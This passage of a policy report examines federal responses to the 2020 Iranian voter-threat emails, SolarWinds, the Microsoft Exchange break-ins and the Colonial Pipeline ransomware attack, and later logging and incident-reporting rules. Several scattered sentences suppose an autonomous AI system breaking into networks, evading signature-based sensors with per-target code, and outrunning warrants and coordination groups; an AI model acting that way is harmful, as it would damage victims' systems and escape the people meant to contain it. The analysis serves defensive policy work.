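Homeland Security told state and local officials on a call that a foreign government was responsible. The call took place before 7:57 p.m., when Political Wire's *U.S. Concludes Iran Behind Threatening Voters* (2020) quoted a Washington Post story about it. The directors of the FBI and CISA and the head of the Justice Department's national security division joined Ratcliffe at the briefing, according to *Intelligence Community Leaders Hold Press Conference on Foreign Election Interference* (Kurup, 2020). Krebs put the time from the first emails to the announcement at a little over one day. Public attribution of WannaCry had taken seven months.

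Much of this speed was possible because the hackers exposed an address by mistake. Analysts linked it to earlier Iranian hacking and checked it against intercepted communications. "Either they made a dumb mistake or wanted to get caught," a senior official told Reuters.

Companies did most of the containment. Google's filters stopped about 90% of roughly 25,000 emails, according to International Business Times' *Iran Implicated In 25,000 Threatening Emails Sent To Democratic Voters*. The Iran Primer's *Part 2* reports that Twitter suspended accounts, and that Facebook removed one after a tip from the FBI. Worldstream, the Dutch company that hosted the exposed address, suspended the account only when Reuters contacted it. Perhaps no agency had asked it to, or investigators preferred to keep watching.

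Officials gave no technical evidence at the briefing, and Cable and Thiel could not independently confirm that Iran was responsible. Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee accused Ratcliffe of politicizing intelligence because he had said the emails were meant to damage Trump. The 2021 indictment of two contractors for an Iranian company strengthened the case against Iran, although no court has tested the charges.

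Officials took longer to find out what the hackers had stolen. That week, one told CyberScoop that "no one is aware of any breach". The advisory confirming the theft came nine days after the briefing.

### Why the agencies worked well together

Because the date was fixed, CISA could plan for specific kinds of trouble. Its staff had prepared for "perception hacks", in which attackers exaggerate a small or imaginary intrusion to shake public confidence. The emails and video closely fitted that description. CISA had also published exercise kits that any local election office could use to rehearse its response to an attack. On Election Day, state officials and voting machine vendors sat in CISA's operations center. When a few jurisdictions had technical problems that morning, the vendors could explain them at once.

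The FBI and CISA also had less to disagree about than they would in a ransomware attack, because both wanted voters to know quickly that the threats were fake. That required releasing intelligence early, and the official who announced the attribution had the authority to declassify that intelligence. Cooperation was less consistent outside Washington, where Krebs said it depended on how well local CISA and FBI staff knew each other.

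An NPR report carried by KETR (2020) linked the fast attribution to years of preparation after 2016. Preparation helps explain how four senior officials gave one message within a day, but the clue came by luck. The announcement also did more good than it would in most incidents, because the main danger was that voters would believe the emails. Announcing who built an autonomous AI system would not stop it from breaking into networks.

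### Did the defense prevent attacks?

There is strong evidence of good coordination, but less evidence that it prevented attacks. In the clearest case, described in the 2021 indictment, the same Iranian hackers had broken into an American media company and could have used its network to publish false stories. The FBI warned the company, which shut the hackers out. They tried to log in again on November 4, the day after the election, and failed.

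In another 2020 case, Cyber Command operators working in foreign networks found that a different Iranian group had access to a city's system for reporting election results. CISA contacted the city and helped it respond, while Cyber Command acted to keep the hackers out, according to The Record's *US gov't stopped Iranian hackers who 'gained access' to 2020 election infrastructure*. The system did not count votes. False results on its website could still have caused panic on election night, though nobody has shown that the hackers planned to post any.

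The effect of other operations is harder to judge. Cyber Command and the NSA acted against Iranian hackers after the emails, according to The Iran Primer, and Cyber Command separately disrupted Trickbot, a criminal network, that October. Russian hackers still got into two election-related systems in 2020 and took voter data from one, although Krebs said the same data was publicly available.

On November 12, 2020, the election councils said there was no evidence that any voting system had lost or changed votes. Paper records support this. Georgia, for example, counted its presidential votes three times. But investigators found no altered votes in 2016 either, when the defenses were much weaker, so an accurate count in 2020 does not by itself show that the new defenses worked.

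### Social media and the firing of Krebs

In 2018 and 2020, CISA forwarded state and local officials' reports of false election posts to social media companies. Critics, including the Republican attorneys general of Missouri and Louisiana, who sued in 2022, called this censorship by proxy. They argued that a message from a federal security agency implicitly pressures companies, and that many of the posts were lawful speech by Americans. House Judiciary Committee Republicans made a similar argument in a 2023 report.

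CISA's defenders replied that the companies applied their own rules, that the agency could not punish them for leaving a post up, and that election officials needed a quick way to correct false information such as a wrong voting date. A federal appeals court found in October 2023 that CISA had probably violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court threw out the resulting order in June 2024 because the plaintiffs had not shown standing to sue, so it did not rule on the free speech question. The Iranian emails are a poor test of either argument, since few people defend a foreign group's right to run fake accounts.

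Trump fired Krebs on November 17, 2020, five days after the councils' statement called the election the most secure in American history. Trump called the statement "highly inaccurate" and alleged widespread fraud. Krebs testified that he had approved the statement but not written it, and that it concerned the hacking of voting equipment. CISA was never responsible for investigating fraud. In April 2025, Trump ordered an investigation of Krebs and accused him of censorship.

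### Cuts in 2025 and the 2026 midterms

The federal government dismantled much of this system in 2025. The Justice Department closed the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February. CISA cut its election staff and services, and Homeland Security stopped funding the EI-ISAC, which then shut down. In August, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence scaled back its center on foreign influence. States paid to replace some services, but they have no substitute for federal intelligence on foreign threats.

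The Election Security Group's status became unclear too. In April 2026, General Joshua Rudd, the new head of Cyber Command and the NSA, told lawmakers he did not know whether anyone had set it up for the midterms, according to Mediafax. On September 22, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered Cyber Command to work with Homeland Security against foreign cyber threats to the election. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Directs Cyber Command, Defense Intelligence to Defend 2026 Elections* (2026) describes the order as widening the Pentagon's earlier role by making the election a priority for all of defense intelligence. Andrew Schoka, who worked at Cyber Command during the 2020 election, told CNN that the group's work takes months of planning and that much of its effect comes well before Election Day.

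CISA published its own plan that week, with guidance on protecting voter databases and voting machines (Coker, 2026, *CISA Unveils Election Security Plan Ahead of 2026 Midterms*). Election officials said the plan, released 40 days before the vote, came too late (ABC News, 2026, *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan comes*). David Becker, who leads a nonprofit that works with election officials, said the timing of the two announcements "suggests this is just theater" (Scripps News, *Hegseth says national security, military cyber forces will guard US election systems*).

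On the eve of the election, the New York Times reported that CISA would be largely absent, according to Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Two years earlier, the agency had run a war room and updated reporters every few hours. This time it canceled its Election Day press briefing. A spokesperson said CISA still had the experts and tools to respond and was stronger than ever, according to an NBC News report cited in Excélsior's *Agencia de seguridad electoral de EU no ofrecerá ruedas de prensa hoy* (2026).

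John Cohen of the Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that had run the EI-ISAC, was more optimistic about local preparation. He told CBN News' *Security Expert* (2026) that in most places police, emergency managers and election staff now planned together.

Trust between the states and Washington may be harder to rebuild than the services. The administration had released sensitive records that states had given CISA, and some state officials said they would no longer share information with it, according to a ProPublica investigation in Salon's *Trump appointees asked federal cybersecurity agency to secretly acquire a voting machine* (2026). RadarOnline's *Trump Aides 'Requested Voting Machines to Hack,' According to Report* (2026) reported that the White House defended the releases as transparency and denied breaking any agreement. Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, a Democrat,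 told CNN that he had added possible interference by the federal government to his list of risks. By November 2, with early voting well underway, there were no reports of serious disruption involving the federal government, according to Enikos' *Ενδιάμεσες εκλογές στις ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek account of CNN's reporting.

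## SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange, 2020–2021

While federal officials were defending the November 2020 election, Russian intelligence officers had undetected access to the networks of several federal agencies. They had come in through Orion, a network-monitoring program from the Texas company SolarWinds. During the cleanup, other hackers, whom the United States later linked to the Chinese government, were breaking into email servers that ran Microsoft Exchange. The government formed a separate coordination group, or Cyber UCG, for each incident. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) describes what both UCGs did.

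### From the first break-in to the coordination group

SolarWinds' chief executive dated the first break-in to January 2019. An earlier account, GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021), dated it to September 2019. In February 2020, the hackers began adding malicious code to a file that SolarWinds then sent out in genuine updates to its Orion software. Customers could download these updates from late March to early June. The code gave the hackers a way into each customer's network, and they chose which customers to pursue.

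SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received an infected update and that the hackers had gone on to compromise fewer than 100. A National Security Council official counted nine federal agencies among the victims. The aim was espionage, although GAO noted that the hackers could have used the same access far more destructively.

The security firm FireEye discovered the campaign in November 2020, when it detected an intrusion into its own systems. The order of events below comes from GAO's two accounts.

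| When | Who acted | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2020 | FireEye | Detects the intrusion, and later tells SolarWinds that Orion is compromised |
| Exact date not given | Microsoft | Tells several agencies that hackers have breached their unclassified systems, and works with other companies to redirect the malicious traffic |
| December 13 | CISA | Issues an emergency directive to disconnect affected copies of Orion |
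| December 16 | National Security Council, FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office | Announce the Cyber UCG |
| December 17 | CISA and the NSA | Publish technical guidance |
| December 21 | FBI | Tells companies how to check whether the hackers have used Orion against them |
| January 5, 2021 | The group's agencies | Say the hackers are probably Russian |
| April 15 | CISA, FBI and NSA | Name Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service |
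| By April 19 | White House | Stands down the group |
| July 16 | Agencies with intruders still to remove | Face CISA's main deadline for finishing |

The emergency directive was the government's main act of containment. CISA issued it under its own authority less than four weeks after losing its director, Christopher Krebs. Agencies had to take affected machines off the network. If they could copy a machine's memory and disks, they were to leave it running so that investigators could examine it. Otherwise, they were to switch it off. This was a practical way to balance preserving evidence against stopping an intruder, but agencies lost a tool they used to watch their own networks.

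### What each agency did

The FBI led threat response. Its agents identified victims and worked on attribution. Its Cyber Action Team, which specializes in digital forensics, went out to collect evidence. CISA led asset response. It advised agencies and companies, and on December 24 it released a free tool for finding intruders in Microsoft cloud accounts.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence led intelligence support. It held weekly calls with the intelligence agencies and sent daily reports to the National Security Council, which hosted weekly meetings with the group's members. No National Cyber Director had yet taken office. The NSA supported the three lead agencies with intelligence and technical advice and also advised the military and defense contractors.

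The White House said the FBI and the Justice Department used their industry contacts and legal powers to narrow the possible targets outside government from 16,800 to fewer than 100. This was one of the most useful results of the response because it let responders concentrate on organizations that the hackers had actually exploited.

### Why no agency had seen the intrusion

The limits on each agency explain much of why the government missed the hackers for so long, a question GAO's review does not examine. The NSA collects intelligence abroad and generally may not monitor traffic inside the United States, where the hackers used servers for part of their operation. General Paul Nakasone, who then led the agency, told senators in March 2021 that foreign hackers knew about this blind spot and used it. The FBI can investigate inside the country, but it usually needs a reason to suspect a crime,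 and nobody had reported one.

CISA ran EINSTEIN, a set of sensors at the edge of civilian agencies' networks that mainly compared traffic with the signatures of known attacks. This worked for WannaCry, since staff could add the worm's signatures on the day it appeared. The malicious code in Orion was new and arrived in a genuine update from a trusted supplier, so the sensors had no signature to match. An AI system that wrote new code for each target would cause the same problem.

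The compromise also began on a private company's network, which no agency had a general right to inspect. In January 2021, Congress gave CISA the power to hunt for intruders on civilian agencies' networks without the agencies' permission, but that power does not extend to companies such as SolarWinds.

### The Exchange break-ins

By January 2021, hackers were using previously unknown flaws in Exchange to break into servers that organizations ran themselves. Microsoft announced the attacks on March 2, and the next day CISA issued an emergency directive ordering civilian agencies to patch affected servers or disconnect them. All 23 major civilian agencies reported that they had done so.

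Most of the servers at risk were outside the government, where the directive did not apply. Microsoft estimated that about 400,000 customers worldwide were exposed. The announcement warned them but also alerted other hacking groups, which joined the attacks in early March. More than 60,000 customers worldwide were eventually compromised, according to an estimate in court filings summarized in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Takes Novel Action to Remove State-Sponsored Hacking Group’s Malicious Code*.

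Many hackers had installed web shells, small scripts that let them control a server remotely. These kept working after the owner had patched the original vulnerability.

The Cyber UCG for Exchange first met on March 16, two weeks after Microsoft's announcement. Companies had helped the SolarWinds group without formally joining it, but about ten became formal members of the Exchange group. They gave officials information about the extent of the break-ins and the obstacles to fixing them. CISA also developed a way to track how many Exchange servers were still exposed and how patching was progressing, so the group could see whether owners were following its advice. Officials had found this much harder to judge during WannaCry.

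The White House credited the companies' participation with speeding up a one-click Microsoft tool that simplified patching and cleanup, which is especially useful for small businesses with no security staff. But Microsoft released the tool on March 15, and by GAO's account the group first met on March 16, so at least some of this cooperation must have started without the formal group.

### The FBI deletes files from private servers

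By the end of March, owners had removed thousands of web shells, but a scan on March 31 still found many in place. The affidavit that SecureWorld quotes has the exact numbers blacked out. Many of the remaining victims were small and medium-sized businesses, according to Morrison Foerster. The security expert Schneier (2021) pointed out in *The FBI Is Now Securing Networks Without Their Owners’ Permission* that criminals were by then using the web shells too.

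On April 9, a federal court in Texas approved a warrant for the FBI to act on the servers itself. The bureau copied the web shells and sent each one a command that made the server delete it. The Justice Department (2021) announced on April 13 that the FBI had removed hundreds of the web shells from computers in the United States. All belonged to one early hacking group, which had given each file a unique name and location, making it hard for owners to find.

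The FBI did not ask the owners first but tried to notify them afterward, by email if it could find a public address and otherwise through their internet providers. The operation did not patch any server or remove other malware that hackers might have installed, so an owner who did nothing could be hacked again.

The legal basis was Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which covers search warrants. A federal magistrate judge can normally authorize searches only within the judge's own district. Under the exception in Rule 41(b)(6)(B), quoted in another Justice Department affidavit, one judge can authorize remote searches in many districts if three conditions are met:

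- The FBI is investigating a violation of the part of the federal anti-hacking statute that covers damage to computers.
- Someone has damaged the computers without authorization.
- The computers are in five or more districts.

The judge must sit in a district where activities related to the crime may have occurred. The rule lets agents search storage media remotely and "seize or copy" information, but does not mention deleting anything. In the Exchange application, which the Justice Department (2021) unsealed in part, the FBI asked to search the servers and "uninstall the web shells".

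The main legal objection rests on this gap. Bloomberg Law's *The FBI's New Malware Eradication Service Is on Thin Legal Ice* argues that the operation's primary purpose was to remove code, while the rule exists to govern searches. One possible reply is that agents who copy a file and then delete it have seized it, much as police seize a burglar's tools. This reply is weaker if the FBI had little use for the file as evidence.

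Other critics objected to the warrant's reach. Techdirt's *FBI Flexes Rule 41 Powers* noted that the FBI acted far outside the Texas district where it had applied for the warrant, on servers it only presumed were in the United States. The Conversation's *The FBI is breaking into corporate computers to remove malicious code* questioned whether courts should regulate cybersecurity without owners' consent. Owners learned of the search only afterward, so they could not object or warn the FBI that a server was unusually fragile.

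The Justice Department argued that the operation was urgent. Hackers could have used the web shells at any time to steal data or launch ransomware, and the servers' owners had shown that they could not remove them quickly. Just Security's *We're From the Government, We're Here to Help* points out that officers facing a truly imminent danger need no warrant. The FBI got one anyway, which at least put its plan before a judge. The case for this operation seems fairly strong, because the command was narrow and leaving the files in place was dangerous. A broader warrant, such as one letting agents patch software or shut down a server, would be harder to defend under the same rule.

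The operation was less legally novel than some coverage suggested. About seven weeks earlier, an FBI agent had applied under Rule 41(b)(6)(B) for a warrant covering computers infected with Emotet, a different kind of malware (Newman, 2021, *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*). The bureau has kept using the rule, including against state-sponsored hackers who infected home and small-office routers (Justice Department, *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*).

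This approach has clear limits in a fast incident, though. The FBI deleted the web shells 42 days after Microsoft's announcement and 13 days after the scan. The FBI also knew exactly which files to look for and could use the hackers' scripts to delete them. An autonomous AI system might change its files before a judge had read the application.

### What GAO examined and what it found

GAO conducted its review from January 2021 to January 2022. Its staff interviewed officials from the National Security Council and the four agencies in the coordination groups. They read directives, advisories and congressional testimony, and collected the reports that the 24 largest federal agencies had filed on each incident. They also asked all 24 for their lessons learned, but only 12 had completed after-action reports.

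GAO's review mainly describes the response. Jennifer Franks, who led GAO's cybersecurity work, told Federal News Network that her team had not done a forensic "deep dive" at individual agencies and had made no new recommendations. Much of the evidence therefore consists of officials' assessments of their own work.

Officials from three of the four agencies said that working with companies had made the response more efficient. Companies helped them determine the size of the SolarWinds campaign and track the progress of Exchange patching. Officials from three of the four also valued the group as a central forum. It met daily at first and later a few times a week, and an FBI official said this helped the bureau coordinate security advisories with other agencies and get the advisories to victims.

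Sharing information was much harder. Officials from two agencies called it slow, partly because law enforcement, the intelligence agencies and companies worked with information at different classification levels. A CISA official said data from law enforcement was difficult to pass on. People were sharing material manually, and officials from CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence wanted a shared channel other than email. Manual sharing was tolerable against spies who had been inside networks for months, but it would be a serious weakness against software that acts in minutes.

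The other major problem was missing logs, the automatic records of who did what on a network. Eight of the 12 agencies with after-action reports said gaps in their network and log coverage had prevented a quick response. Five had to buy new tools or reconfigure old ones. Some agencies kept logs for 90 or 180 days, and others kept none.

Even 180 days of records was too short for SolarWinds. An agency that started looking on December 13, 2020 could see back only to June 16, when the infected updates were no longer available for download. It might find later activity by the hackers, but the record of how they got in would usually be gone. When CISA asked the 23 major civilian agencies about their cloud systems, 11 said they had enough data to reconstruct the previous 180 days and six said they did not. The others gave no answer or said the question did not apply.

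Agencies also differed on how serious the incident was. Five of the 24 reported SolarWinds to Congress as a major incident, although the National Security Council official had counted nine compromised agencies. Of the 19 that did not, 16 gave GAO no further explanation. The agencies may have judged the likely harm differently. But inconsistent ratings can affect how the government organizes its response, because under PPD-41 a breach that an agency classes as a major incident is automatically significant.

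The White House also did not fully follow PPD-41, which requires a review and a report within 30 days after a Cyber UCG dissolves. The National Security Council carried out a 60-day review of SolarWinds but restricted its contents. Several officials told GAO there would be no formal review of Exchange, even though the Exchange group had tried the more ambitious arrangement with companies.

### Did the groups coordinate the response or record it?

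The most urgent steps in the SolarWinds response did not depend on the group. FireEye found the intrusion and CISA ordered agencies to disconnect Orion before the group existed. Microsoft and other companies redirected the hackers' traffic, a tactic similar to the one that had worked against Conficker and WannaCry.

Besides recording these steps, the group narrowed the list of victims, gave consistent technical advice and agreed on a public attribution. Franks agreed with a Federal News Network interviewer that the agencies had played together like a string quartet. Each agency could have done its own part alone, but victims would have been more likely to get conflicting instructions. The group mainly coordinated the investigation and recovery, and it had dissolved by April 19, before recovery was complete. The main deadline for removing the hackers was about three months later, and CISA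 was still working with affected agencies that August.

The Exchange group is more likely than the SolarWinds group to have changed the outcome. It met while thousands of servers were still exposed, included companies that could reach the servers' owners, and had figures showing whether patching was working. But it started two weeks after Microsoft's announcement, and no one can tell how much slower patching would have been without it. Most of the evidence that it helped comes from people who took part.

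Neither group had to work very fast. Taking three days to form a group made little difference against a spying campaign that had run for most of a year, but the Slammer worm infected nearly all its targets in ten minutes. If an AI system moved at anything like that speed, a group formed in the same way would probably be too late to do more than investigate and help with recovery.

### New rules on reporting and logs

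In May 2021, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, partly in response to SolarWinds. The order addressed contract terms that restricted what technology suppliers could tell the government about incidents on federal systems. It called for standard response procedures, which CISA published that November. It also created the Cyber Safety Review Board to study major incidents, and told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, to set rules for keeping logs.

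OMB issued those rules in August 2021 as memorandum M-21-31. Agencies had to keep the most important categories of logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cheaper "cold" storage, according to Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector* (2026). In December 2023, GAO found that 20 of 23 agencies had missed that August's deadline for reaching the advanced level, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). The agencies blamed staff shortages, technical difficulties and limits on sharing threat information.

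On May 22, 2026, OMB replaced the memorandum with M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*. In it, OMB director Vought (2026) wrote that keeping vast quantities of data "without clear utility" had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Agencies must now keep logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. If they suspect a compromise, they must give logs to CISA and the FBI on request, as far as the law allows, and meet the requested deadline "to the greatest extent practicable". The rules exempt national security systems and certain military and intelligence systems.

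A year of logs would have been enough for most SolarWinds victims. On December 13, 2020, those logs would have reached back to December 2019, more than three months before the first infected update. They would not fully cover an intrusion as long as the one at SolarWinds itself, which began nearly two years before anyone announced it.

The memorandum is also inconsistent about how long agencies must keep logs searchable. Its baseline requires six months, but its "advanced" level, the highest with a deadline, requires only three. An agency could meet every target that has a deadline on the retention scale and still miss the baseline.

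In CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* (2026), Nick Leiserson, a former official in the National Cyber Director's office, criticized OMB for canceling the old logging rules immediately, before CISA had written the guidance for the new ones. He thought this would give agencies a reason to stop budgeting for logs for six months or more. John Harmon of Elastic, which sells log-analysis software, praised the new memorandum's flexibility and its focus on detecting threats in real time.

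CISA's guidance, published in August, emphasizes whether security staff can use the logs during an attack (Zorz, *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, 2026). Agencies had until November 18, 2026 to submit their plans (Federal News Network, *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging*, 2026). Counting from the same publication date, they have until early July 2027 to reach the advanced level. The rules cover systems that contractors run for agencies, but generally not a software supplier's own network, where the SolarWinds intrusion began.

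## Colonial Pipeline, May 2021

Less than three weeks after the White House stood down the SolarWinds group, a ransomware attack led the Colonial Pipeline Company to shut the country's largest fuel pipeline. The pipeline runs 5,500 miles, from Gulf Coast refineries to New York Harbor, and carries about 45% of the East Coast's fuel, or some 100 million gallons a day. The attackers belonged to DarkSide, a criminal group the FBI was already investigating.

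### From the ransom note to the restart

Just before 5 a.m. on Friday, May 7, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in Colonial's business network, according to chief executive Joseph Blount's statement to a House committee, *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021). The account below draws mainly on that testimony and on his answers a day earlier to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, recorded in the committee's *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022).

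| Time since the note | Who acted | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 1 hour | Colonial's control room | Starts closing the pipeline, and finishes at 6:10 a.m. |
| Within hours | Colonial | Calls the FBI |
| 7 hours | FBI | Brings CISA into a call with the company |
| First evening | Blount | Decides to negotiate |
| 1 day | Colonial | Pays the ransom |
| 4½ days | CISA and the FBI | Publish a joint advisory |
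| 5½ days | Colonial | Begins returning all its lines to service |
| 6 days | Colonial | Announces that the whole system has restarted |

The intruders had been inside Colonial's network since at least April 29, when one of them logged in with an employee's username and password, Cybersecurity Dive reported, citing testimony from Mandiant, the private response firm Colonial hired. They used an old remote-access account that Colonial had not meant to keep in use and that required only a password.

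The ransomware encrypted computers on the business side, including finance systems that Colonial was still restoring a month later. The pipeline's controls run on a separate network, and by June Mandiant had found no evidence that the attackers had reached it. But nobody knew this at 5 a.m. on May 7, so the control room supervisor shut the pipeline to keep the ransomware from spreading to the controls. Blount told senators that even a 1% chance of that would have justified the shutdown. Anyone at Colonial may stop work that looks unsafe, so the supervisor did not need an executive's approval.

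This made containment fast, but the shutdown also caused the fuel shortage. Drivers began panic buying, and nearly 16,000 gas stations ran out of fuel, according to Senator Josh Hawley at the hearing.

Reopening took much longer because Colonial needed some of the encrypted business systems to run the pipeline safely. Managers considered operating all of it by hand but decided repairing those systems would be quicker. They did run small sections manually, which was possible partly because some older employees remembered how. Staff also drove more than 29,000 miles to inspect the line, in case someone had attacked it physically as well.

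### Why Colonial paid, and what the FBI recovered

When Blount decided to negotiate, he didn't know how much of the network the attackers had damaged. Colonial turned out to have good backups, but checking them took days. Blount wanted the attackers' decryption key as another way to restore the systems, and said he was worried about ambulances, other emergency services and airports. Colonial had rehearsed responding to cyberattacks, but its emergency plan did not cover ransoms.

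The FBI discourages ransom payments because they encourage more attacks. Blount knew this, but did not believe the subject came up in Colonial's conversations with the bureau on the first day. Colonial paid on Saturday. At a White House briefing on Monday, Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, declined to say whether the company should pay, according to Nextgov's *Energy Department Leading White House Interagency Response to Pipeline Attack* (2021).

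It is hard to tell whether the payment shortened the shutdown. Blount said the key worked "to some degree", and with good backups Colonial might have managed without it.

Colonial paid 75 bitcoin, worth about $4.4 million at the time. On June 7, the Justice Department announced that it had recovered 63.7 of them, or 85%, under a court order. Because bitcoin's price had fallen, the recovered coins were worth $2.3 million, 52% of the ransom's original dollar value.

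The main reason was a fall in bitcoin's price. Dividing the dollars by the coins gives about $58,700 per bitcoin at payment and $36,100 at recovery, a drop of 38%. This drop accounts for about $1.4 million of the $2.1 million shortfall. The other $0.7 million was the value, at the May price, of the 11.3 bitcoin that investigators did not recover.

Blount thought that working with law enforcement from the start may have helped. But Senator Rob Portman warned that the Justice Department would not be able to recover payments in other cases.

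### How CISA found out

Colonial called the FBI's Atlanta office on Friday morning. Agents there referred the company to the San Francisco office, which specialized in DarkSide, and said they would bring in CISA. CISA was on the phone soon after noon.

On May 11, CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, told senators that Colonial had not contacted his agency. He did not think the company would have done so if the FBI had not alerted CISA, CyberScoop reported. When Senator Portman asked whether this was a problem, Wales said it was, according to Utility Dive.

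Blount disputed this at the June hearing, saying Colonial would have called CISA itself if the FBI had not offered to. His explanation is plausible, since managers had many other agencies to call that morning. But CISA was not among the agencies they had to notify, so Wales had some reason for doubt.

The slow arrival of technical evidence was probably a bigger problem than the missing phone call. CISA knew about the attack within seven hours, but on Tuesday it was still "waiting for additional technical information", according to Breaking Defense's *CISA Lacks Key Data On Colonial Pipeline Hack* (2021). Behr and Vasquez reported in *Pipeline hack exposes federal holes in U.S. cyber oversight* (2021) that Colonial gave Homeland Security some of this evidence late on Wednesday night. Other companies might have had the same ransomware on their networks, and Wales said that even a couple of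 days' delay could determine whether they found it before criminals activated it.

Blount, by contrast, said Colonial had shared technical clues with both agencies during the incident. Both accounts could be true if the FBI received much of the material first. Blount said CISA had published material that the FBI was comfortable releasing. If so, the delay arose partly because preserving an investigation conflicted with warning other victims.

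CISA mostly warned others. Its joint advisory with the FBI, published on Tuesday evening, explained how to reduce the risk from ransomware, and the agencies later added clues specific to DarkSide and Colonial. In *Cyber Threats in the Pipeline*, Goldstein (2021), a senior CISA official, testified that the agency also held a call with more than 8,000 participants from across the country's infrastructure. CISA did no technical work on Colonial's network because the company had declined federal help with repairs. Colonial could decline because Mandiant was available, but a victim can't assume such a firm will be free when many companies need one at once.

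### Why the Energy Department led

The White House named the Department of Energy as the lead agency, while the FBI ran the criminal investigation. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the part of Homeland Security best known for screening airline passengers, was responsible for pipeline security. Nextgov reported that officials did not mention TSA when they listed the agencies involved.

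Pipelines fall into two of the government's infrastructure sectors, energy and transportation. The Department of Energy is responsible for the first, and the Departments of Homeland Security and Transportation share the second. Bennie Thompson, the Democrat who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, called the incident an attack on "critical transportation infrastructure" in *Joint Subcommittee Hearing Statement of Chairman Bennie G. Thompson* (2021).

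Choosing Energy made sense because the emergency was mainly a fuel shortage. The department's analysts could estimate how bad the shortage would get and compare other ways to move fuel. TSA's role was to help pipeline companies prevent attacks, and it had few people even for that. Its pipeline security staff had shrunk to one position in 2014 and had grown to 34 by the week of the attack.

Blount said the arrangement worked well for Colonial. He joined a daily 5 p.m. call through the Department of Energy instead of briefing each agency separately. If one official asked for something Colonial could not know yet, a specialist from another agency could explain why. He later recommended that Congress name a single point of contact for future incidents.

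Other agencies relaxed rules or looked for other ways to move fuel. The White House's *The Biden-Harris Administration Has Launched an All-of-Government Effort* (2021) lists their actions as of Tuesday evening:

- The Environmental Protection Agency suspended some gasoline standards for a week in Washington, D.C., and parts of Maryland, Pennsylvania and Virginia, so that stations there could sell fuel that would normally break the rules.
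- The Department of Transportation let fuel truck drivers work longer hours in 18 states and Washington, D.C.
- Its pipeline safety agency said it would not penalize Colonial for using emergency staff who lacked some of the usual qualifications.
- Its rail and maritime agencies looked for trains and ships that could carry extra fuel.
- The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) prepared to order Colonial to give priority to the places with the worst shortages, if a company shipping fuel asked for this.

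Blount thought the trucking changes had helped get fuel to customers. The White House did not estimate how much extra fuel any of these steps supplied.

### Was there a Cyber UCG?

The government probably did not form a Cyber UCG for Colonial Pipeline. The White House said it had convened an "interagency response group" and did not call it a Cyber UCG. The published member list included the FBI, CISA and the Department of Energy, but not the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which would have been a core member of a Cyber UCG. The group's stated work was also mostly about fuel.

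As with WannaCry, this evidence is not conclusive, because officials may have used a unified coordination group without announcing it. PPD-41 would have required one if Colonial was on Homeland Security's list of owners of the most critical infrastructure, but the department keeps that list confidential.

A Cyber UCG would probably have added little for Colonial, since the FBI and CISA were already working together and the company had its own responders. It might have helped other potential victims by giving CISA a forum to press for the technical evidence sooner.

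### The first binding rules for pipelines

Before the attack, TSA relied on voluntary guidelines, which recommended that pipeline companies report attacks "as soon as possible." The agency had also tried to schedule a cybersecurity review of Colonial. Blount denied refusing the review and said the pandemic and an office move had delayed it. He doubted that the review would have found the old remote-access account.

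FERC's chairman, Richard Glick, wanted mandatory rules for pipelines similar to those already in place for high-voltage electric grids. Kimberly Denbow of the American Gas Association replied that attackers would get around any regulation faster than officials could write it. Paul Stockton, a former Pentagon official, conceded that mandatory standards were slow to develop but said they gave every operator a minimum to meet.

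TSA issued its first binding directive for pipelines in late May 2021. Companies had to report cyber incidents to CISA, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, and compare their defenses with TSA's recommendations. A second directive, in July, required specific protections and a plan for recovering from an attack. TSA rewrote it a year later to give companies more choice in how they met its goals, after the industry complained the original was too rigid.

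### The 72-hour reporting law

Congress went further in March 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the law to concerns after SolarWinds and Colonial. Covered companies must report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CISA can subpoena a company that does not comply.

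These duties don't apply yet, because they depend on a final rule that CISA has not published. Poireault (2026), in *US*, lists missed target dates in October 2025, May 2026 and September 2026. CISA sent the rule to the White House on October 1, according to MeriTalk, and the review was still under way in mid-November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date.

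If the rule had applied to Colonial, the company would have had to report the ransom payment to CISA by Sunday, May 9, and the attack by early Monday. CISA would have had both reports before Wales testified on Tuesday, though perhaps without much technical detail, since investigators were still working out what had happened. Companies must send updates as they learn more.

A 72-hour reporting deadline is much too long to help contain an attack that spreads in minutes, but the reports could still help officials see that separate incidents have the same cause. The law also may not fully cover an autonomous AI incident, because it applies to incidents that a company suffers. A developer whose AI system broke into another company's network might not have to report it if the developer's own systems were unharmed.

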